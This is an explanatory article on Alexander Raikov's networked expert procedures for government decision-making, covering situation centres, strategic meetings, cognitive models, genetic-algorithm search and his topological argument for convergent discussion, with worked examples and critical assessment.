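# Alexander Raikov on networked expert procedures and collective intelligence with AI

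## What is networked expertise, and how did Raikov come to it?

Networked expertise, or e-expertise, is the practice of collecting and combining expert judgement over computer networks to support a decision. The principal, who requests it, is usually an official or a senior manager. Specialists in different places answer the principal's question online, comment on each other's answers and, in some versions, agree on a single recommendation. A moderator runs the session and keeps it to its plan. The principal then makes the decision. Alexander Raikov, a Russian control scientist, helped develop the method after working for some years in the Russian president's administration.

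### Raikov's career and the situation centres

Raikov graduated in radio physics and electronics in Moscow in 1974. His two research degrees, of 1982 and 1993, dealt with the automatic classification of documents and the automation of office work in public authorities. According to HSE University's *Alexander Raikov*, a staff profile, he developed automated control systems for the government until 1993, then headed the information-analytical department of the president's administration and coordinated the president's situation centre until 1999. According to MDWiki's *User:Packtrif/Alexander Raikov*, a user-written draft, he worked in the department from 1992 and at the situation centre only from 1996. The draft gives no source for those dates, and *Author Biographies*, a page attached to a paper by Raikov and four colleagues, matches the university's account.

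A situation centre is a staffed room with data, displays and models where leaders work through decisions with experts. The White House has had one since the early 1960s. Russian centres trace back to 1958, when the military engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed a national network of computing centres, under army control, to help run the Soviet economy. The state never built it, according to Шедий (2021) in *Становление и тенденции развития системы ситуационных центров как ключевого фактора повышения эффективности*. Shedij (the journal's transliteration) works at the academy of the Federal Guard Service, the agency that supervises today's centres. According to the paper, a situation centre differs from ordinary office automation in that people in a meeting can calculate the consequences of a decision while they are still discussing it.

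A presidential decree of July 2013 ordered a linked system of such centres. Remizova, in *ФСО — под контролем*, counted 50 new ones after nearly five years, and by 2021 the whole system had more than a hundred, according to Shedij. Many of them failed to improve management, as the agencies that built them had to admit. Shedij attributes this to budgets spent mostly on equipment, no connection to outside data, leaders who were not ready to use the centres, and staff unprepared for modern expert methods. Raikov's work bears on the last of these problems, since it concerns what people do in the centres and over the network.

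After leaving the administration, he turned to consulting. HSE University credits him and his team with about 60 projects since 1999, for clients including the president's administration, the city of Moscow and Kazakhstan. He directed NSA Ltd from 2000 to 2021 and for many years also held a research post at the Institute of Control Sciences of the Russian Academy of Sciences. His Math-Net.Ru index entry, *Raikov Alexander Nikolaevich*, still lists him there, but *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* (Raikov, Giretti, Pirani and colleagues, 2024) gives his affiliation as the Jinan Institute of Supercomputing Technology in Shandong, China. Slides dated 26 March 2026 (Raikov, 2026) list him as its chief scientist.

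### The 2010 book and the people in a session

The fullest statement of the method is the Russian book *Сетевая экспертиза* ("Networked Expertise"; Губанов, Коргин and colleagues, 2010). Raikov led the team. His co-authors, Dmitry Gubanov, Nikolai Korgin and Dmitry Novikov, came from the Institute of Control Sciences and worked on social networks, game theory and the design of decision rules that people cannot cheat. The book's claims belong to all four. An English successor, *E-Expertise: Modern Collective Intelligence* (Gubanov, Korgin and colleagues, 2014), keeps the same five-chapter plan in 112 pages.

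The four treat networked expertise as ordinary expert consultation extended by network technology. They are interested in procedures for questioning people and expressly exclude "expert systems", the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to put a specialist's knowledge into software.

In their scheme, the principal, who can be one person or a board, commissions the work, uses the result and takes the final decision. An expert is a specialist who can assess the matter within his or her competence and is responsible for the conclusion. The analyst condenses the experts' many answers into something short enough for the principal to read. The moderator coordinates the group work and enforces the rules for submitting opinions. Under the model regulations in the book's appendix, the moderator sends out the request, explains it to experts who ask, checks that replies come in and declares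 each stage finished. The moderator may also add experts to the mailing or pass the question to a moderator in another field. An organiser and a specialist in methods support the session. One person can fill several of these roles, though the authors advise against the principal filling all of them, except in something like a meeting with deputies.

The experts can be a fixed group or anyone who wants to contribute. Gubanov and colleagues cite two examples of open participation, the public calls for comment on Russia's draft police law and on Moscow's traffic jams, each of which quickly drew several thousand proposals. The formats range from a simple questionnaire to an online strategic meeting chaired by the principal.

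### Advisers who filter

The case for networked expertise starts from the limits on a principal's time and attention. No army commander knows, or should know, which trench each soldier is in. Advisers have to compress information on its way up, and they can distort it, either because there is too much of it and much of it is uncertain, or because they have interests of their own. The authors write that advisers in the usual arrangement can "filter" and "dose" what the principal learns, and that a management system becomes less stable with each added level of hierarchy.

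Their remedy is to let the principal question any expert, professional body or public group directly over a network, and so get past the "dense front" of advisers to the raw opinions. They do not expect the principal to do this often. The possibility matters most, presumably because an adviser who knows that the principal can check has less reason to slant a briefing.

It is less clear how much filtering the remedy removes. Gubanov and colleagues concede in a footnote that a senior principal without analysts would be overwhelmed by the flow, and that mass consultations sometimes require somebody who "translates" the results. The analyst can slant a summary just as the adviser could slant a briefing, but there is now a record of the original answers that the principal can open.

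The book also describes a different use for the method. Sometimes, the authors argue, a principal knows the situation better than anyone and wants to make an ambitious decision that the staff advise against. If the staff do not understand the decision, they will carry it out badly. The principal should then start a procedure in which the group "ripens" to the level of the decision, with outside experts filling the gaps in its knowledge. This is a sensible way to win commitment, but it is hard to reconcile with the wish for unfiltered advice, because a procedure meant to persuade people of a conclusion is a poor test of it.

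### Ordinary and networked expertise compared

The authors rate the two kinds of expertise against each other on some twenty points. The ones that matter most for cost, speed, conformity and preparation are these:

| | Ordinary | Networked | The authors' qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding and assembling experts | High | Low | Sometimes a keyword search is enough; distance no longer matters |
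| Cost of running the consultation | High | Low | Can become high if the experts must agree, or if only a precise target group may take part |
| Speed | Low | High | Only with well-tested technology and standard aims and subjects |
| Influence of conformity on the result | High | Medium | Experts sit apart, which leaves room for original judgements |
| Need for scientific and methodical preparation | High | Very high | Free-form answers are hard to standardise |
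| Labour of processing, per unit | High | Low | The total can still be large once new methods and training are counted |

The table presents judgements without measurements to support them, and its last column substantially qualifies the advantages listed in the middle ones. Networked expertise is cheap and quick when someone has already built the software, trained the moderators and standardised the question, but strategic problems are seldom standard. Raikov's own strategic meetings are also meant to produce agreement among the experts, which the authors single out as something that can make a session expensive.

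The rating for conformity also needs a caution. Working at a distance may weaken the influence of the loudest participant, but the authors also want to score experts and publish a rating, partly as a reward. That can bring conformity back, since in studies of models they cite, experts who care about their rating try to guess the likely result and report that.

### What can go wrong

Gubanov and colleagues acknowledge that networked expertise has drawbacks. Experts who do not meet for a long time lose what the book calls spiritual, felt communication. People without proper qualifications can take part. When there are many participants, there may be unnecessary private exchanges, and it is harder to bring opinions towards a common estimate, which may reduce trust.

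More experts do not always produce a better answer. According to the book, an organiser can invite many experts to assess a "simple" object without worrying much about their qualifications, but a few highly professional experts may do better with a complex one. This is hard to reconcile with the book's slogan that ten non-professionals can quickly produce a professional thought. It also counts against the method's obvious use, because the problems that reach a head of government tend to be complex.

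Disagreement among experts can still be useful. Different views let the principal see a subject from several sides and may lead to an unexpected solution. The fact that experts cannot agree can also be important information.

One chapter covers manipulation, and models a consultation as a game between people with their own interests. It classifies manipulation by who acts on whom (principal on experts, experts on principal, or experts on each other) and by what they influence: the membership of the panel, the participants' rewards, the permitted answers, the procedure, or what people believe. It identifies twelve workable combinations. A principal can pack the panel or buy opinions. He can choose the order of questions, and theorists of agenda-setting have shown that someone who knows every expert's preferences can reach practically any decision that way. He can also tell each expert in confidence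 what the others supposedly think. Experts can exaggerate their estimates. If the organiser averages them, an expert who wants a higher figure than the likely result has reason to name an extreme one.

No general cure exists. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a standard result about voting, shows that when at least three outcomes are possible and people may hold any preferences, the only rule that never rewards a false report is one that lets one preselected person dictate the outcome. Designers therefore look for cases where preferences are more restricted. In a network, openness and repeated contact make it harder for a principal to bribe or mislead the experts, since they can compare notes and will remember. But the same free contact lets one expert bluff the others out of the principal's sight, which the authors count among the most dangerous forms of manipulation.

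### The autonomous mechanism

In a special case that the book calls an autonomous mechanism, the principal hands the whole choice to the experts and asks for one proposal. Each expert presents a proposal to the others and states its worth. The group forwards the proposal with the highest stated worth, and the principal then pays every expert in proportion to that proposal's actual worth.

Let expert *i* have a proposal of true value *vᵢ* and claim a value *rᵢ* for it. The group picks the proposal *k* with the largest claim, and everyone receives *c·vₖ*, where *c* is a fixed share. The claims affect pay only by determining which proposal is picked.

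As an illustration (the numbers are invented), suppose that three experts hold options worth 4, 7 and 6, and that each receives a tenth of the chosen option's value. If all are honest, the group forwards the 7 and everyone gets 0.7. Now the first expert passes off the 4 as a 9. The group forwards it, and everyone's pay falls to 0.4, the liar's included. Modesty does no good either: if the owner of the 7 calls it a 5, the 6 wins and everyone gets 0.6. When the others tell the truth, a false claim either changes nothing or replaces the best option with a worse one. (Honesty is the best answer to honesty only. Faced with a false 9, the owner of the 7 would do well to claim 10.)

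This appeals to the principal because he gets one recommendation instead of many, and the experts have a reason to find the best one. But he no longer sees the experts' disagreement, which the same authors call useful.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. Experts must know exactly what their own proposals are worth, which the authors state explicitly. That is plausible for an engineer choosing between known designs, but much less so for a plan to develop a region over twenty years. The principal must eventually be able to find out the real value, because the experts' pay is based on it. The experts must also have no outside stake in the choice. Suppose that, in the example, a contractor will reward the first expert with 0.5 if the 4 is accepted. Lying then brings the expert 0.9, against 0.7 for honesty, and any outside gain above 0.3 would make lying more profitable. Gubanov and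 colleagues themselves note that a principal may meet experts who represent lobbying interests and are paid by them.

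## How does a networked strategic meeting work?

Gubanov and colleagues describe seven formats of networked expertise, which differ mainly in how closely the experts have to work together.

| Format | What the experts do | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Answer a question in a short free text on goals, relevant factors, obstacles and measures | Quick, for one pressing question |
| Scaled questionnaire | Score each question on a fixed scale, so that software can combine the answers | Sometimes at least 30 experts |
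| Monitoring | Rate a situation again and again | Until the problem is closed or, for a standing topic, at least once a month, say |
| Online brainstorming | Produce unusual ideas under a strict moderator | Up to three hours in one version |
| Strategic meeting | Agree on goals, problems and actions, with the principal in the chair | Up to 25 people, two or three moderators |
| Strategic congress | Do the same for a wider range of interests, from citizens to regions and companies | Up to 250 people, more than 25 moderators |
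| Self-organised community | Discuss freely online, while software looks for useful ideas and capable experts | No fixed size |

The larger formats reuse the smaller ones. A strategic meeting, for instance, includes questionnaires and brainstorms. Online brainstorming needs firm control because the experts are apart and have to quickly make sense of a stream of text and voice messages. The moderator may alternate five-minute bursts of ideas with time to think, or pose a question in the evening and ask for the experts' ideas in the morning. The congress is much less developed, with a single paragraph that mentions special ways of speeding up agreement but doesn't describe any.

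The papers describe the strategic meeting in far more detail. The experts are usually members of the principal's own team. The main argument for networked expertise was that it lets a principal get past the usual advisers, but such a meeting does little to achieve this unless the moderators also bring in outsiders.

### Goals and factors

The moderators first send everyone the purpose and tasks of the meeting. They then ask one or two questions to get people talking, such as how each participant would sum up the situation in one sentence, or how they would want it to look in a year.

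Next the group builds a tree of goals by filling in three tables. The first holds the main goal. The second holds up to ten goals that the group would like to reach but that are outside the principal's direct control, and the third holds up to twenty that team members can achieve themselves. For example, a town that wants to stop young people leaving might put that goal in the first table, higher wages in the region in the second, and more nursery places in the third. The authors suggest weighting the goals with the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights by comparing two items at a time. If there are only two goals and the group judges one three times as important as the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

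The participants then list about 120 factors that shape the situation. They sort them into internal factors, which the principal controls, and external ones, which the principal can barely influence. They also separate favourable factors from unfavourable ones, which gives the four categories of a SWOT analysis: strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Statistics are available for some factors, such as inflation, but only expert judgements for others, such as the political importance of an issue. The method has to put both kinds on the same map.

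### The cognitive model

To draw that map, the experts take the factors two at a time and score how strongly one affects the other. The result is a cognitive model, in which weighted arrows join the factors. Two factors that affect each other have an arrow in each direction. If a factor has no arrows, the experts look at it again.

A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows how such a model works. The head of a public office wants to improve its service. Training raises the skill of the staff, with a weight of 0.6, and skill raises the quality of service, with a weight of 0.5. But training also takes money away from the service, so another arrow, with a weight of −0.2, runs straight from training to quality. To find the effect of one unit of training, multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths:

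0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.1

Training therefore helps, but only slightly. Hiring experienced people raises skill by 0.8 and so raises quality by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. (To keep the example short, hiring takes no money from the service.)

This calculation solves the direct problem of working out what follows from an action. In the meeting, the participants first pick out the levers, which are the factors that the principal can change at once, such as an appointment or a pay rise. They separate these from factors that the principal would like to change but cannot do so directly or quickly, such as the level of protest. They then choose combinations of levers as scenarios, and the software simulates how each scenario would affect the goals.

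The simulation follows these effects over time. A diagram in undated slides by Raikov shows arrows leading from control factors through intermediate factors to target factors, with time steps marked along the way. If every arrow in the example takes a month, training lowers quality by 0.2 after one month, and better skills raise it by 0.3 only after two. A principal who judged the training after one month would see only the drop in quality and cancel the training.

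The advice depends on the weights. If training's negative effect on the service is really 0.4 instead of 0.2, its net effect is −0.1 and the advice reverses. In the book's sequence, the weights come from polling the experts, and how the moderator combines their answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If half the experts score an influence at +0.5 and the other half at −0.5, the average is zero. The arrow then disappears from the map, which no longer shows that the experts disagree.

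Considering every possible connection can also take too long. With 120 factors, the experts have 14,280 possible arrows to consider (120 × 119). At five seconds each, one person would need almost twenty hours. Combining factors first can shorten the work. *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper on Raikov's method, mentions a later meeting on tourism in a large city, where the participants found about 70 factors and condensed them into 15 before scoring the connections. Fifteen factors leave 210 possible arrows, which would take less than twenty minutes at the same pace. However, broad factors hide differences. "Staff development", for example, could cover both training and hiring, which have quite different effects in the illustration.

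### Working back from the goal

Principals often know what they want to achieve and need to find out what to do to achieve it, which is called the inverse problem.

Suppose that the head of the office wants quality to rise by 0.3. If *t* is the amount of training and *h* the amount of hiring, the plan has to satisfy

0.1*t* + 0.4*h* = 0.3

One answer is *t* = 1 and *h* = 0.5. Another is *t* = 0 and *h* = 0.75, and there are infinitely many in between. Choosing among them requires further information, such as cost. The first plan uses one more unit of training than the second and a quarter of a unit less hiring, so it is cheaper only if a unit of training costs less than a quarter as much as a unit of hiring. If neither lever can go above 1, the largest possible gain is 0.5, so a principal who demands 0.7 has to find another lever or lower the target.

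A person can do this on paper with two levers. Ten levers with five settings each give 5¹⁰ plans, or nearly ten million. A computer that simulates a thousand plans a second could try them all in under three hours. With twenty levers it would need about 3,000 years, so it has to search without trying every plan.

### The genetic algorithm

For this search Gubanov and colleagues suggest a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly selects, combines and randomly alters candidate solutions. Raikov and S. A. Panfilov had already patented a system that finds levers with a cognitive model and a genetic algorithm, on an application filed in May 2009. Raikov's slides show the stages as coding, an initial population, selection, crossing and mutation. Applied to the office, they look like this:

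1. **Coding.** The software writes each plan as a row of numbers, here the amount of training and the amount of hiring.
2. **Initial population.** It makes up some plans at random (A to D in the table below).
3. **Selection.** It runs each plan through the cognitive model, measures how far the result is from the target of 0.3, and keeps the best plans, B and C.
4. **Crossing.** It combines parts of the survivors. Plan E takes its training from B and its hiring from C.
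5. **Mutation.** It changes a number at random. In plan F, hiring falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

| Plan | Training | Hiring | Gain in quality | Distance from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| E (B crossed with C) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| F (E after mutation) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |

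The software then repeats the process from selection with the new plans until one is good enough or the results stop improving. In this example one lucky mutation was enough, but a real search may need hundreds of rounds. Crossing did not help by itself, since E is further from the target than C, but it produced a plan that one small change turned into an exact answer.

Mutation matters because selection and crossing only rearrange what the plans already contain. If no plan in the first population includes any hiring, crossing will never produce one that does. Gubanov and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a "chance opinion" from a "chance" expert, someone outside the regular panel, can act as a mutation in a brainstorm. They credit the underlying procedure, a "genetic consilium", to V. I. Protasov, who published it in 2009.

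The comparison is a good argument for inviting a few outsiders, but it leaves out how a group selects among suggestions. Software tests a mutated plan by the same measure as every other plan, whereas people in a discussion may reject an odd suggestion because of who made it. The authors say that the competence of chance experts is the hardest to assess.

A genetic algorithm may miss the best plan and settle on a local optimum, a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one. Suppose that a small amount of training only disrupts the work, while a large programme transforms it. If a search starts among plans with little training, each cut in training improves the plan, so the search may end at zero without ever trying the large programme. Raikov warns that different runs can give different local optima, that none of these need be the best overall, and that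 the manager still has to make the decision. One precaution is to run several autonomous genetic algorithms in parallel, as Akopov, Beklaryan, Thakur and colleagues (2019) do for social, economic and environmental planning in *Разработка параллельных генетических алгоритмов вещественного кодирования*.

Some models may not need a genetic algorithm. In the office example, every effect is proportional to its cause. For such models, linear programming, a standard mathematical technique, finds the cheapest plan exactly, even with hundreds of levers. A genetic algorithm's random search is more useful when the model has thresholds or effects that depend on one another.

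### From the model to a plan

After the simulations, the participants return to their lists of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats and fill in a matrix that the book calls the "window of opportunities", with internal factors along one side and external factors along the other. In each cell, the experts enter a number from −1 to 1 for how much that combination matters to solving the problem. A cell gets a high score if a threat strongly affects one of the principal's strengths. In the office, experienced staff and a nearby employer who pays more might be such a combination.

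The software totals the rows and columns, taking into account how the factors affect one another, and the totals show which factors deserve attention. The paper does not explain what a negative score means. If it marks a harmful combination, simple totals can mislead, because a factor with scores of 0.9 and −0.9 totals zero, the same as a factor with no importance.

The group uses the high scores to list the problems in order of priority. It then rewords each problem as a direction for action and adds measures and projects, which usually correspond to the factors behind the problem. For example, "experienced staff are leaving for better pay" might become "keep experienced staff", with a long-service bonus as one of the projects. An analyst who knows the subject then writes up the recommendations as a note in whatever form the principal accepts, often a policy outline with a plan of action.

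The book gives two versions of this order. The detailed one puts the matrix after the simulations, but a shorter outline of the same meeting puts the list of problems before them. According to the book, the matrix totals can be used to select factors for further work, so a group that follows the shorter outline and does this first has a much smaller map to score. In the detailed version, people fill in the matrix knowing what the model predicts, which may improve their scores or simply pull them towards the model's answer.

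In either order, people write the plan, not the model. The model can show that hiring has more effect than training, but people decide which problem this solves, what to call it and which project to fund. They also supply all the goals, factors, weights and matrix scores. The software sends out the questions, combines the scores, runs the simulations and searches for plans.

### What the software does with the experts' messages

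Free text is harder to divide between people and software. Gubanov and colleagues write that beyond a certain volume, nobody can process the experts' texts by hand, and that the idea of a large networked community then fails. They therefore include a content analysis module, which picks out people, events and other objects in the texts, stores them in a database and counts them. It also classifies each expert's attitude to these objects as positive or negative, groups the texts by subject, and searches for the causes of problems and for hidden connections. During a brainstorm, a separate window shows the software's interpretation of the messages as they arrive. Gubanov and colleagues also want the software to mark the loudest words in voice messages.

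A second kind of analysis, "connect analysis", ignores the content of messages and records who sends them to whom. The authors hope this traffic will reveal things that people do not state, such as trust, stress or a hidden connection between events. They recommend it partly for cases where the law or company rules prevent anyone from reading the messages, but add that it must comply with personal data law. The pattern of messages can show who is at the centre of a discussion. Trust is much harder to infer, since two experts may write to each other often because they work well together or because they cannot agree.

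The text analysis is also meant to detect conformist and opportunistic experts. This could help a principal who suspects that a panel is repeating the expected answer. But the analysis can't determine why experts agree from their texts alone, so ten experts who independently reach the right conclusion will look much like ten who copied it. If experts know that software is checking for conformity, some may also exaggerate their differences.

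Raikov and his colleagues then built these functions into a single system. *Convergent decision support system with genetic algorithms and cognitive simulation* (Raikov and Panfilov, 2013) presents a cloud service that combines cognitive models with genetic algorithms to help participants in different places agree faster. Slides by Ermakov, Klimenko, Raikov and others show separate terminals for participants, organisers and moderators. The system behind them has modules for the cognitive model, text statistics, speech analysis and the "semantic interpretation" of data, which means linking the model to material, such as documents, that gives its factors meaning.

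By 2020 the software had also taken over part of the modelling. In the sequence described in *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence*, people name a few initial factors and influences, and the software drafts the rest of the model from a large collection of documents or with a neural network trained on them. The group's leader assesses the draft, the group marks the goals and levers, and the leader corrects the draft. The software then solves the direct and inverse problems. This removes most of the tedious scoring, but the experts no longer build the map themselves. That is a possible problem because, according to the 2010 book, managers and staff mostly believe only the models they have built.

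The paper's tests of the drafting used collections of 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,868 documents. On the largest, the software identified the factors of a model with 93% accuracy. Raikov's *Convergent synthesis of cognitive model based on deep learning and quantum semantics* gives the same figure for recognising the elements of cognitive models. This accuracy helps at the first stage, because a group that starts from a nearly complete list is less likely to overlook something, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the final advice. In the office example, software could find all four factors and still recommend the wrong plan if it gave the arrow from training to quality a weight of −0.2 when the true value was −0.4.

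## Why should the discussion converge, and what is "holistic discourse"?

An error in a single arrow can reverse a model's recommendation, and Raikov's theory is largely about how a group can still reach a sound decision. His rules for this, which he calls the convergent methodology, set out how a moderator should structure information so that the discussion moves towards an agreed decision. Along the way, the discussion should become a "holistic discourse", his term for one in which the group grasps a problem as a whole, including what the participants cannot put into formal terms.

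### Insight and what models leave out

Raikov values holistic discourse because he thinks it leads to insight, which he defines as a decision people reach by anticipating the future or comprehending the whole rather than by logical analysis. Insight comes suddenly, after repeated failed attempts. Group insight is the same event in a team. He wants such decisions to be good and "non-causal", meaning that nobody could have derived them from the known facts and rules.

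Raikov wrote *Human-Machine Duality* (2022) with Massimiliano Pirani, an Italian engineer who works on industrial control and systems of software agents. The paper describes how an insight usually happens. The solver searches for a long time with little apparent progress, until some outside event supplies a cue. The idea then arrives in a "cognitive snap", and the solver works out the details. Raikov and Pirani want to shorten the search.

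This makes it hard for a group to tell whether it has had an insight. A group that suddenly agrees on a bad plan may feel the same as one that has found a good one. "Non-causal" may also mean only that nobody has noticed the cause, such as a half-remembered case from years ago.

The same paper separates two layers of meaning in a model. Denotative semantics links the model's terms to things, data and documents. Cognitive semantics covers the thoughts and feelings behind the terms, which Raikov considers non-formalizable. In the earlier example of the public office, the denotative meaning of "staff skill" lies in test results and years of service. Its cognitive meaning might include older employees' fear that training is a prelude to dismissal. The weights on the model's arrows do not record that fear, so somebody has to raise it in the discussion.

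The format of a networked session makes this difficult. Raikov (2010), in *The New Paradigm of the Situation Centers Development*, recommends tightly regulated messages, with answers of no more than five to seven words and short discussions of them. An employee can hardly explain a fear of dismissal in seven words, so most of the holistic part must happen in the discussions, or in people's heads, where a moderator cannot check it.

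### Why strategic questions are unstable

According to Gubanov and colleagues, choosing among ready-made options by fixed criteria usually leads to an "inertial" path, in which the organisation continues what it already does. A principal with an ambitious goal instead faces an inverse problem. Raikov notes that such problems are ill-posed, but argues that the right structure, together with information from experts, can make the solutions more stable, even when the problem consists of concepts with no measurable distance between them.

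Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The office example has already failed on the first two counts: no plan raised quality by 0.7, and infinitely many plans raised it by 0.3. Instability shows up even with training as the only lever. A unit of training raises quality by 0.3 through better skills and lowers it by 0.2 through its cost. To raise quality by 0.05, the office needs

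0.05 / (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.5 units of training.

If the cost arrow is really −0.25, it needs

0.05 / (0.3 − 0.25) = 1 unit.

An error of 0.05 in one arrow has doubled the answer. At −0.29 the answer is 5 units, and at −0.3 no amount of training helps. The direct problem is much less sensitive to this error. With half a unit of training, changing the arrow from −0.2 to −0.25 lowers the predicted gain by only 0.025.

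Raikov's worry about instability is well founded, because experts cannot judge weights this finely. His surveys use five- or seven-point scales, which he converts to the range from −1 to 1. On a seven-point scale, neighbouring answers are a third of a unit apart, more than six times the error that doubled the training.

### The rules and the theorem behind them

Raikov and Pirani, in *Contradiction of modern and social-humanitarian artificial intelligence*, also from 2022, give four rules for a convergent discussion:

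1. Rank the goals in a tree, by level and importance.
2. Keep the meanings of the model's terms clearly separable.
3. Sort the resources into a finite number of classes.
4. Have the decision-makers add information that lies beyond logic and formal models.

Raikov's fuller advice to moderators includes looking for weak and non-obvious factors and building a "verbal bridge" from the available means to each goal.

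The rules about meanings and resources come from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and continuity, with or without a measure of distance. This suits Raikov's material, since nobody can say how far "trust" is from "reputation". He relies on work by V. K. Ivanov, who in 1969 published a paper on ill-posed problems in topological spaces. The basic result is a standard theorem:

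*If A is a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space F to a Hausdorff space U, then the inverse map, from the image of A back to F, is continuous.*

Here F contains the possible plans, U contains the possible results, and A is the model that works out the result of each plan.

| Term | Meaning | Counterpart in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Plans that are close enough together have results as close as one likes | None |
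| One-to-one | Different plans never have the same result | None |
| Compact | Whenever a collection of open sets covers the space, a finite number of them already cover it (an open set contains some room around each of its points) | Finitely many classes of resources |
| Hausdorff | Any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap | Clearly separable meanings |
| Image | The results that some plan in F actually produces | None |

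A 24-hour clock face shows why compactness matters. Each time from 0:00 up to, but not including, 24:00 has its own position on the dial, and the position changes continuously with time. The inverse, reading the time from the position, is not continuous, because the time jumps from 23:59 just before the top to 0:01 just after it. The theorem does not apply because the interval excludes its endpoint, 24:00, and so is not compact. Adding 24:00 would make it compact, but 0:00 and 24:00 would then share a position, so the map would no longer be one-to-one.

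Any closed subset of F, meaning one that includes its own boundary, is compact because F is compact. A is continuous, so it maps this subset to a compact set, which is closed because the target space is Hausdorff. A therefore maps closed sets to closed sets, which means its inverse is continuous.

*Human-Machine Duality* lists almost the same conditions but requires a "closed graph" instead of continuity. This means that if a series of plans approaches some plan and their results approach some result, that result belongs to that plan. The condition is weaker than continuity, but it is still enough when F is compact and the map is one-to-one.

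### From the theorem to the meeting

The mathematics is sound, but a moderator does not meet its conditions just by following the rules. One condition is compactness, which requires that every open cover of a space contain a finite selection of sets that still covers it. Finding one finite cover is not enough to show this. Suppose a group sorts budgets into "small" (under 2 million) and "large" (over 1 million). These two classes cover every possible budget, but if budgets have no upper limit, the space of budgets is not compact. The sets "under 1 million", "under 2 million", "under 3 million" and so on also cover every budget, but no finite number of them does.

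Limiting the range of each lever would help more than using categories. If training can range only from 0 to 1, endpoints included, the possible amounts form a compact space. If every lever has such limits, the space of their combinations is also compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Raikov has used a "fuzzy" version of this theorem in his work on holistic discourse. The group could instead treat each category as a single point. A finite set of points is always compact, but if the points are all separate, continuity means very little because no plan has close neighbours.

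The Hausdorff condition is also weaker than the rule modeled on it. On the number line, 0.3 and 0.3000001 are mathematically separable, but no expert could tell them apart in practice.

The rules don't require anyone to check that the map is continuous or one-to-one. With two levers, the office model is not one-to-one, since many plans give the same gain. Real organisations also have thresholds where continuity fails, such as a pay cut that sets off a strike. Mathematicians often repair such problems by adding a criterion, such as choosing the cheapest plan, and call this regularisation. In slides from 2017, Raikov lists a strict regularisation method for topological spaces next to an analogue optical computer, apparently as topics for future research.

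Even a model that meets every condition can give unstable advice. With training limited to between 0 and 1, the one-lever model is continuous and one-to-one, its plans form a compact space, and its results lie on the number line, which is Hausdorff, yet the required training still doubled. Continuity means that sufficiently small errors have small effects, but the theorem doesn't specify how small the errors must be.

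The theorem also doesn't describe how people reach agreement, since it has no variables for participants or time. A group can settle on an unstable plan in ten minutes or argue for months about a stable one. A stable answer can also be wrong. If a unit of training actually raises quality by 0.1 but the model uses 0.4, its answers will be much more stable than with the correct value, but the office will do only a quarter of the training it needs.

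Raikov's descriptions of the conditions also differ. The English abstract of Raikov (2010), *Distributed expert evaluation for decision support*, calls them "sufficient", which would mean that any discussion meeting them must converge. The Russian abstract of the same article calls them necessary, meaning that no discussion can converge without them. Of the two papers with Pirani, *Contradiction* uses "necessary" and *Human-Machine Duality* uses "necessary and sufficient". In the theorem, compactness helps guarantee a continuous inverse but is not necessary for one. For example, doubling a number has a continuous inverse (halving) on the whole number line, which is not compact.

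A defender could reply that the rules are practical guidance and do not need a proof. Ranked goals stop people from quietly working for different ends, separable terms prevent arguments about words, and a finite list lets a meeting finish. Raikov himself accepts inexact models, which in his view help people find an answer without supplying it, and he thinks an approximate solution may be enough. This is reasonable, and the rules are a good way to chair a meeting. But topology cannot show that they speed up agreement, so the case for them has to come from comparing meetings that use them with meetings that do not.

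### Quanta, chaos and signals

Raikov also borrows from physics, sometimes as an analogy and sometimes as an account of how thought works. Quantum semantics began mostly as an analogy. In *The New Paradigm*, Raikov suggests treating a word the way quantum mechanics treats an electron, as both a particle and a wave. The visible word is the particle, and its "shadow" meanings are the wave. He compares a quantum bit to a coin spinning in the air, which he says contains all its states at once. The complement of a word in a text is then all the other words within its subject. In practice, this means looking beyond the vocabulary that normally goes with a topic. For example, if everyone in the office talks about discipline, a moderator might ask why nobody has mentioned pay.

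That is useful advice, but it doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. A spinning coin is an ordinary object with a definite position at every moment, whereas the possibilities in a quantum bit can cancel each other out. The comparison with words includes no such cancellation.

In *Human-Machine Duality*, Raikov and Pirani note that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10²⁶ atoms, and that atoms can become entangled, so that measurements on them show linked results even at a great distance. They suggest that such links "perhaps" underlie the unconscious and insight. But all objects are made of atoms, including the conference table, whose quantum behaviour makes no difference to the meeting. Raikov and Pirani would have to show that quantum effects survive at the scale of neurons and change what people decide, and they report no measurement of either. Even then, entanglement could not carry one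 expert's thought to another because, as they acknowledge, it transmits no information between the participants.

From thermodynamics Raikov takes the idea that a discussion needs a balance of order and chaos. His 2017 slides express this as a condition for stability:

*P·P′ + (S₁ − S₂)·(S₁′ − S₂′) < 0*

*P* stands for logic, *S₁* for chaos and *S₂* for the problem's links with other problems. If the dashes mark rates of change, as they usually do, the left side is the rate of change of ½[*P*² + (*S₁* − *S₂*)²]. Engineers use such expressions, called Lyapunov functions, to show that a system is settling down. Suppose that logic is at 3 and falling by 1 an hour, while chaos minus outside links is at 2 and rising by 1 an hour. The left side is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so the discussion counts as stable even though it is becoming less logical and more chaotic. The formula makes more sense if *P*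 and *S* measure departures from some desired level, but the slides give no such level and no units.

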